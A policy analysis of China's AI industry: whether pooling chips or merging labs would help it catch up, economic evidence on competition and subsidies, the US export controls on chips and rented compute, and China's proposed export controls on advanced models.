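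Chinese chips can also train models. China Telecom has pre-trained a large model on Huawei chips. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. But an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Chinese labs can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

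Rented and smuggled chips would be especially hard to bring into a national pool. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Beijing can't order a Malaysian company that rents out chips to hand them to a national project, and Washington may now cut off the supply. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips amounted to roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

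Pooled chips would also still be spread across many sites. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres belonging to over 60 operators. Only 52 AI centres in the country have more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 часа. Horinger, one of the largest, has less than 2% of China's total as estimated by the Institute for Progress. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 centres like Horinger, and the connections between them would be much slower than those inside one building. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, according to 80,000 Hours.

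Spreading chips across several sites hinders research less than it hinders a single giant training run. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, and many of these fit in one data centre. A pooled lab could run different experiments in Horinger, Wuhu and Shanghai without connecting the sites. So pooling might speed up its research even if its largest model grew only a little.

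Most of the chips are also used to serve users. ChinaTalk estimates demand at about 431,000 H100-equivalents for running finished models and 128,000 for training. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia to serve customers, and has no current plans to train models on them. A merged company would still have to serve its predecessors' customers, so it could not use all the pooled chips for training.

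If every company used the same proportion of its chips for research, pooling would still multiply the leader's research compute by 1/s, and the result would not change. The gain is smaller if the leader already uses a larger share of its chips for research than the companies it absorbs. Suppose the leader uses 40% of its 25 units for research and the others use 20% of their 75. Pooling would add 15 research units to the leader's 10, which multiplies its research compute by 2.5 instead of four, and the gain in the invented example falls to about eight months.

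Together, these obstacles would reduce the gain further, though some of them overlap. For a well-run pool, a gain of several months seems a fairer guess than a year. A badly run pool could set the labs back at first, because moving teams and rewriting software would delay the models already in training.

Finally, a merger changes which ideas get tested. Separate labs waste compute by repeating each other's failures, and a merged lab could avoid much of that. But separate labs also back different ideas. If five labs each try a different approach, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will work. A merged lab could still try all five, but its managers might instead put most of its chips behind their favorite, and no other Chinese lab would be left to show that a different approach worked better.

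ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does to make up for having fewer and weaker chips. It says this would be difficult because the Chinese companies compete so hard with each other.

### Does rivalry raise or lower innovation?

Economists have found reasons to think merging would make the labs stronger and reasons to think it wouldn't. One reason it might not is that competition can give labs a stronger incentive to innovate. Suppose two labs have equally good models and each makes a profit of 10 a year, while a lab that pulled clearly ahead would make 50. Pulling ahead would raise a lab's profit by 40. If a price war cut the profit of equally matched labs to 2 and the leader would still make 50, pulling ahead would raise a lab's profit by 48.

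The same price war has a different effect on a lab that has fallen far behind and earns nothing. Catching up would once have earned it 10 a year but would now earn it only 2, so it may decide that catching up isn't worth the cost. Fierce competition therefore encourages innovation at companies that are level with their rivals and discourages it at those far behind. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the two effects in an "inverted U", in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases.

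Chinese AI shows signs of both effects. The leading labs are closely matched and release new models every few months, while Baichuan and 01.AI gave up general models when they could no longer keep pace. Merging the leaders would remove competitive pressure from the labs that probably benefit from it most.

One counterargument is that a merged Chinese lab would still have American rivals, especially for foreign customers. Competition would be weaker at home, because American companies restrict access to their best models from China, and many Chinese users reach Claude only through unofficial resellers. The other counterargument is that a merged lab would keep the whole benefit of its inventions, while separate labs have less reason to invent because rivals can copy them. But China's labs already publish much of their research along with their open weights, so a merger would add less shared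 knowledge than in a more secretive industry.

The theory can't show where Chinese AI lies on the inverted U, but studies of how Chinese companies have responded to subsidies and competition offer some evidence.

### Shipbuilding: too many yards, and then a whitelist

In the 2000s the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's largest shipbuilder. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied the results in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014. The government offered production subsidies, investment subsidies for expanding yards and entry subsidies for opening new ones. Later it added a consolidation policy, under which officials drew up a whitelist of firms and directed support towards them, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute.

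Much of the support was hidden, so the researchers could not just add up government payments. They built a mathematical model in which each firm weighs its costs against expected future profits when deciding whether to enter, how much to invest, how many ships to build and when to close. They inferred the size of the subsidies from the firms' actual choices, then used the model to estimate what would have happened without the policy or with a different mix of subsidies.

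Barwick and colleagues found that the policy greatly increased investment, the number of new yards and China's share of the world market, but the returns were low. The policy left the industry divided among many firms with idle capacity, and the extra ships pushed down prices worldwide. Production and investment subsidies could be justified if the aim was a larger market share. Entry subsidies were wasteful, and *Industrial policy* (2019), an earlier article by the same authors, found that these subsidies had received the largest part of the support.

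An earlier version of the study, *China’s Industrial Policy*, concluded that the government could have greatly reduced the waste by directing subsidies to more productive firms. That seems to support consolidation, but the whitelist didn't target firms well. The 2019 article reports that it left out the most efficient ones.

The finding about entry subsidies probably applies to AI too. More than thirty provincial governments support their own AI companies, and when a province pays for another weak lab, that lab takes chips and engineers that a stronger one could use better. Chips are even harder for China to replace than shipyards were, so the waste may do more harm in AI than in shipbuilding.

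The shipbuilding whitelist is a less certain guide to AI. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds picked AI companies that later grew faster than privately funded ones, and the state got involved with DeepSeek and Moonshot only after both had succeeded. Officials may therefore choose better in AI than they did in shipbuilding. But a lab can lose its lead within a year, while a shipyard's advantages last longer. An AI whitelist drawn up in early 2025, for example, might well have left out Xiaomi.

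The study offers less evidence about mergers themselves, because the whitelist concentrated support on selected yards without combining them into one national company. The study also measured costs, output and profits. Shipyards mostly built more ships by known methods, while the main question for an AI lab is whether it will discover something new.

### Manufacturing: aid that keeps companies competing

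*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) looked at innovation more directly. It used data on all medium-sized and large Chinese enterprises from 1998 to 2007 to test whether productivity grew faster when support (subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs) went to more competitive industries.

They measured competition with the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and cost as a share of the price:

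Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

A company that sells a product for 100 yuan and can make one more for 90 has an index of 0.1. If it could charge 150, the index would be 0.4. A high index means customers have few alternatives, and a low one indicates strong competition.

Productivity grew faster when support went to competitive industries or increased competition within an industry. Aghion and colleagues counted support as increasing competition if it was spread across more of an industry's companies or favoured younger and more productive ones. In an earlier version of the study, they argued that state aid does more for productivity and new products when it isn't concentrated on one firm or a few.

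The earlier version explains this with a model of two innovative companies. Both can enter the same fast-growing industry, or one can choose a different industry to avoid competing. If they stay apart, both can earn comfortable profits without innovating much. A subsidy that brings them into the same industry makes them compete, which gives each a reason to improve.

This finding and the shipbuilding study both support giving money to productive companies, although they seem to conflict on how many firms to back. According to the shipbuilding study, the policy divided the industry among too many firms by paying new yards to open whether or not they were efficient. This finding instead supports spreading money across companies that have already shown they can compete. For AI, the two findings together are an argument for backing perhaps five or ten strong labs rather than a single national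 laboratory or a new company in every province.

That is close to what the Chinese state has done so far, since its funds have backed several labs that compete with each other.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the manufacturing study. Its results describe the average factory in a period when Chinese industry was mostly catching up with existing technology. Governments may also have directed aid to industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make the aid look more effective than it was. The Lerner index would be hard to apply to AI labs, which can charge far more than it costs to run a model and still lose money overall.

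The biggest difference is compute. A typical manufacturer could use a subsidy to buy another machine, but a Chinese AI lab may be unable to buy enough advanced chips even if it has the money. When ten labs divide a limited supply, each may have too few chips to test an idea that works only in a very large model. Neither study accounts for this shortage, so both probably understate the benefits of concentration in AI. The shortage strengthens the case for sharing chips more than the case for merging labs, since separate teams could take turns using one large site.

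### What AI 2027 expected

The best-known forecast of Chinese centralisation is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a race in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research. In the scenario, China begins combining its AI research in 2026 into a national effort led by a fictional company called DeepCent.

*Why America Wins* explains that the AI Futures Project expected China to keep about 15% of the world's compute and to bring two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one project. It expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute. That would be only one and a half to two times as much as the Chinese project, even though the United States had five times as much as China. On this basis, the scenario put China three to six months behind through 2028.

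The AI Futures Project assumed that China would rapidly centralise its AI development, and described this assumption as favourable to China. If the assumption is wrong, the American lead should grow.

By early December 2026, the centralisation had not happened. China's leading labs were still separate companies, and the state-run Huanxin platform had 2,200 chips, far less than two-thirds of the country's supply.

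The lag was nevertheless close to the forecast. Most recent estimates put it at six to seven months, just above the scenario's range. China came almost as close to the US as the AI Futures Project expected it to with a centralised programme, even though its chips were divided among many companies and the compute gap between the leading labs was much larger.

Distillation and other forms of fast following probably explain much of this. The scenario included theft of American research and model weights, and *Why America Wins* describes how easily methods spread between companies. But its main argument was that concentrated compute would decide the race. Chinese labs seem to have made up for their lack of concentrated compute largely by learning from American models and from each other.

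Pooling might still have helped. A centralised project might have had the same access to American models' outputs and more chips to use with them, and its lag could have been shorter than six months. The scenario also runs through 2028, so China still has time to centralise. It would have a stronger reason to do so if American companies blocked distillation, because Chinese labs would then depend more on their own chips.

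## Do US chip controls work, and how do they affect China's industry?

US export controls have kept Chinese AI labs short of advanced chips, but the labs' capability lag behind their US rivals has not clearly grown since the controls began in 2022. A rule on rented chips, in force since 19 November 2026, will probably slow some labs in 2027, and Moonshot is especially exposed. The shortage favours companies that own data centres or have a supply of Huawei chips, so the controls may push China's industry to consolidate.

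### What the controls cover

The October 2022 rules required a licence to export advanced chips, and the tools to make them, to China. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

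At first, the rules restricted a fast chip only if it could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so manufacturers could slow the connections and keep selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped that condition and added a limit on performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

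The 2023 rules also cover sales to Chinese companies abroad. An exporter needs a licence to sell restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Other controls make it harder for China to produce its own chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have kept these out of China since 2019. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS in 2023 restricted more equipment for making advanced chips, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese rules. 80,000 Hours adds that since December 2024 the United States has banned selling China the very fast memory that AI chips need.

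### The reversals over the H20 and H200

US policy on which chips China may buy has changed several times. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025. In July the administration agreed to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

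In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for a much stronger chip, the H200, on their merits. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States and checks on remote users. President Trump also imposed a 25% import tariff on these chips. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the tariff worked as an export fee because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which the US had restricted since 2022.

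This time the Chinese government held back sales by telling AI companies to wait before buying H200s, to protect the domestic chip industry. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. During 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits.

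In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could apparently rent them. The 2023 rules restricted chips "for an entity" based in China without saying whether this covered a foreign data centre with Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote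 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The gap may have been partly deliberate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that unregulated renting let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American suppliers and gave the government the option of cutting off access later.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 758 would take about two years to do as much computation as the largest known Chinese training run. Chinese labs can therefore still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not for training a leading model.

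Sellers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to share this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese users. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment. Another part makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi.

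The rule has several weaknesses:

- It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show. A company could claim the exemption and then use the chips for something else, and BIS would have to check.
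- BIS may lack the legal authority for parts of it. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have clearly extended its powers to renting. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not.
- The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. ChinaTalk doubts that it will do so consistently.

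BIS also claims that the 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Operators that relied on the earlier advice could therefore face penalties for past business. This may make them cautious even if BIS rarely enforces the new rule.

### What Congress may add

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

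- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also contains limits on remote access. As first introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by passing a resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock.
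- **The MATCH Act** would further restrict chipmaking tools. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but they would now need permission instead.

Nvidia defeated a similar effort in 2025 with help from the White House, but its position weakened in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for tighter controls grew in both parties after a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data centre company that already faced allegations of supplying restricted chips to China. Trump also supports keeping Blackwell chips out of China, which makes a veto over that part of the package less likely.

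### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

The capability lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was six to seven months in autumn 2026, so the controls have not visibly widened it. They may still have worked, because Chinese labs might have caught up if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

The labs themselves provide more direct evidence of a shortage. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of computing capacity had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more chips for training. Export controls explain only part of the shortage, because American companies are short of chips too. Amazon, for example, does not expect to meet demand for its cloud service in 2026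 or 2027.

Three labs have given more specific accounts of delays or limits, either publicly or through people familiar with their work.

**Z.ai** missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A source told Reuters that American companies' defences against distillation had partly held up the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times). The same person expected the rule on rented chips to delay it further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware relied on the Reuters report but attributed the existing delay to reduced access to chips. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

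**Moonshot** usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which has not happened, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027, a year after Kimi K3. The person also said that chips available in China could not make up the loss. Defences against distillation have slowed Moonshot, which has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy.

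**MiniMax**'s founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, Global Times reported. MiniMax responded by redesigning the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations. Yan said M4 was 55 times as efficient overall as the company's system of two months earlier. But the November rule can't explain much of the shortage, because M4 came out just two weeks after the rule took effect. MiniMax's share price had also collapsed by then, which made it more expensive to raise money for chips.

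Chip limits and distillation defences are separate constraints on Chinese labs, but they probably reinforce each other. A lab that can't distil needs more compute for reinforcement learning, and losing access to rented chips makes that compute harder to find. ByteDance could help distinguish the two effects, since it has reportedly banned distilling other companies' models. If its releases also slow down in 2027, chips will be the more likely cause.

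Large companies expect delays too. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by early December the research company SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

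ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, the country's compute for frontier work would be a little more than a month behind where it would otherwise be by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat less than 60% of rented compute. The effect on models would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs can still learn from American research.

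### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have already trained several models on domestic chips. One of the best documented is Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. In late November the company broadcast the state of the training system live for three days. The Ascend chips are relatively weak at one kind of calculation, so China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the model's design to rely on it less. This and other changes made training 15% to 30% faster.

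China Telecom's model is much smaller than a frontier model, and it uses only about 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters for each token. Meituan says it trained the much larger LongCat-2.0 on domestic chips too. ByteDance has pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. These cases show that the chips can handle every stage of training, but none of these models was the best in China.

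DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, will be a harder test. DeepSeek has been training it on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times). DeepSeek reportedly plans to use its future data centre in Inner Mongolia to serve customers, but this does not rule out the claim, because V5 may be using other Ascend chips. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

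Running finished models on domestic chips is easier, and the software for it is improving. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and produced 138 tokens a second. Revenue was about 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Other companies that adopt the software can avoid some of the work DeepSeek had to do.

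The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is developing FlagOS, software that supports 35 chips from 21 companies. Developers can use it to adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day. FlagOS could reduce their dependence on Huawei, although a model that runs on a chip doesn't always run efficiently on it.

Foreign customers for Huawei's chips face legal risks. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may limit Huawei's sales abroad, which would leave more chips for Chinese developers.

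### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Huawei's production is growing quickly. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). All companies together shipped about 2 million data centre AI chips in China over the same period, according to Global Times, so Huawei's share was about 28% if the two counts are comparable.

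Huawei still makes far fewer chips than its customers want. It plans to produce around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ascend 950DT performs about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is roughly half the speed of an H100. If all 750,000 chips matched that speed, they would equal about 375,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs rent roughly 1.2 million H100s for frontier work, more than three times as many.

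Nvidia's next generation is much further ahead. Its Rubin chip can perform 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second when running models, compared with 2 quadrillion for the Ascend 950DT. Rubin's memory also delivers data about five times as fast.

Memory may be harder for Huawei to replace than any other part. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of the company's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. With only today's supply of Chinese-made memory, Huawei could make about 120,000 of its latest chips a year instead of 750,000, assuming the same percentage applies to that model. Chinese memory makers are likely to increase production before the stockpiles run out, but Huawei currently makes more chips than it could without foreign parts.

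### Do the controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls argue that they work when governments enforce them. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. According to 80,000 Hours, the controls also cost American companies little at present, because other customers buy the chips that China can't.

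Critics argue that the controls create a competitor. In the Townhall article, a former US congressman compares them to a 1998 law that placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost customers. Huang also argues that China should keep relying on American technology, though Nvidia would profit from this.

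The strongest reply from supporters of the controls is that Beijing had already decided to build its own chip industry. When the US allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying them. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales would help Chinese labs train frontier models in the short term without changing China's push for its own chips.

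However, most leading Chinese labs kept training on Nvidia hardware even while officials promoted Chinese chips, and ByteDance and Alibaba tried to obtain over a million H200s abroad. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the latest restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips. Companies that move to Huawei will report faults, write software and train engineers to use its chips, which will make it easier for the next customer to switch. These companies might not return to Nvidia even if the US later lifted the controls.

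Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so it can't quickly replace the Nvidia chips that the US withholds. The extra demand raises its prices sooner than its output. The argument that the controls buy time therefore depends on restricting tools and memory as well, because a ban on chips alone would send customers to Huawei and leave it free to expand.

The critics' case is stronger in the long run, because higher prices give Huawei more money for research. Hindustan Times puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. The controls could give American labs an advantage for the rest of the 2020s but leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor in the 2030s. People who expect the most important advances in AI within a few years have more reason to accept that trade-off.

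The reversals have made the policy less effective on either view. Chinese companies learned that they could not rely on American chips, which gave them a reason to invest in alternatives. For long periods, they could also rent or buy powerful chips to train their models. A stable policy, whether strict or permissive, would have avoided one of these problems.

Controls can also change what Chinese companies build. According to Rhodium Group, limited compute has encouraged China to focus on spreading cheap models through its economy. The new rule has little effect on companies that build applications with existing models. Jia Zijian, who founded the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

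### Do the controls concentrate China's industry?

Each control affects a different group of Chinese companies, and some of them hurt large companies more than small ones.

| Control | Who feels it most | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced chips sold to China | All developers, but especially those that can't afford the higher prices | Favours companies with plenty of cash |
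| Limits on tools and memory | Huawei and a few state-backed chipmakers such as SMIC, then all their customers | Gives chip suppliers more influence over which labs can grow |
| Limits on buyers with Chinese parents | Large companies with foreign subsidiaries | Slightly reduces their advantage over start-ups |
| Limits on chips rented abroad | Moonshot, because it depends on them; ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, because they use the most | Favours labs with chips in China |
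| Limits on foreign factories making Chinese designs | ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi | Makes private companies more dependent on Huawei |

The rule on rented chips has the clearest link to consolidation. Moonshot prefers to rent from overseas providers, while China Telecom, a state-owned company, has its own data centres and trains on Huawei chips. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that, after the rule appeared, Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, rather than the usual 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A lab with other ways to get chips would have had little reason to accept those terms.

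Moonshot's contract was about 1% as large as the $12.58 billion of business that SemiAnalysis counted, so much bigger customers must account for most of the disruption. Tencent lost a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle in early November, before the rule took effect. ByteDance probably rents much of the capacity at the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia. But both companies also have data centres in China and profits from other businesses. ByteDance may also keep some of its foreign chips under the exemption for recommender systems, which wouldn't help Moonshot.

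An example with invented numbers shows how the rule could shift the balance between labs. Suppose three labs each have 100 units of compute, of which the first rents 80 abroad, the second 40 and the third 10. If the rule stops 60% of this rented compute, the labs are left with 52, 76 and 94 units. The third lab's share of the total rises from 33% to 42%, even though it has lost compute too. This gives the third lab a substantial advantage, but all three could still compete.

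The rule puts the most pressure on mid-sized labs. A small company that rents fewer than 758 H100s can carry on, and a large one can use its own data centres. A lab like Moonshot needs thousands of chips to stay near the frontier but doesn't own enough. If it can't get them, it may have to release models less often, specialise as Baichuan did, or accept help from a larger company.

Moonshot is looking for other suppliers. It has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. Even 8,000 B200s would be about 24 times the limit in the new rule, so the data centre would need a US licence. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It could also turn to its shareholders, since Alibaba runs a cloud service and China Mobile owns data centres.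 Relying on one of them for chips could give that shareholder influence over Moonshot's plans, though Moonshot would remain a separate company.

Controls on tools and memory may concentrate power more than the rule on renting does. They directly affect only a few chipmakers, but these companies can't produce enough chips for everyone. Huawei has to decide which customers to supply first, and the government may influence that decision. DeepSeek has an advantage because it has worked closely with Huawei and has state-owned shareholders. A private lab without such ties may have to wait longer or pay more. The MATCH Act would make this problem worse if it reduced Chinese production before new suppliers appeared.

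The limits on foreign factories also favor large companies over smaller labs. ByteDance and Baidu design chips partly to avoid depending on other suppliers. If TSMC and Samsung can't make those chips, ByteDance and Baidu will have to compete with smaller labs for Huawei's, which the larger companies can more easily afford.

The November rule can account for at most part of the recent consolidation, because some deals came before it. Alibaba and Tencent reorganised their AI units in March, and state-owned companies invested in DeepSeek in October. No leading lab is known to have merged or left the market since 19 November, and existing data centre contracts can continue until mid-February while operators apply for licences. Earlier controls may have contributed to the consolidation, because they raised the price of Nvidia servers in China, which was one reason DeepSeek sought so much money.

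## Are both governments now restricting the models themselves?

Neither government has done much so far to slow the spread of models. China has proposed export controls on its most advanced AI models, but it plans to approve open releases automatically. It has also begun collecting information about AI exports, which would make stricter controls easier to introduce later. The United States has had no general control on model weights since it rescinded one in May 2025, although in June 2026 it briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

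### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

Governments can track chips more easily than model weights. A cluster of 100,000 chips has to leave a factory, cross a border and sit in a building with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. They would fit on one hard drive, and an internet connection of one gigabit a second could transfer them in a little over six hours. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.

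Because nobody can recall published weights, an export rule has to take effect before release.

Foreigners can also use a model without receiving its weights. When a company in Brazil sends a question to a model on a server in China, it gets back only the answer. Controls on weights alone don't restrict this kind of service. To stop foreigners from using the model at all, a government has to control access, which requires identifying customers.

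Even a copied model is of limited use to a country that lacks the chips to run it for many users.

### What China has proposed

MOFCOM keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's owner sold its American assets. The 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery manufacturing, which China dominates. In July 2026 MOFCOM was consulting large AI and chip companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

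On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the result, Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence.

The prohibited group includes software that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, and AI agents for sensitive settings such as defence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

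The restricted group includes the core technology of advanced large models. This means the weights, but also important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
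- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The compute threshold matches one that ChinaTalk (2026) traces to a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, the American diffusion rule of January 2025 and a California law, SB 53. No released Chinese model is known to have reached that threshold. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of it. If they grew fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, they would reach the threshold in about a year, though the chip shortage may slow them.

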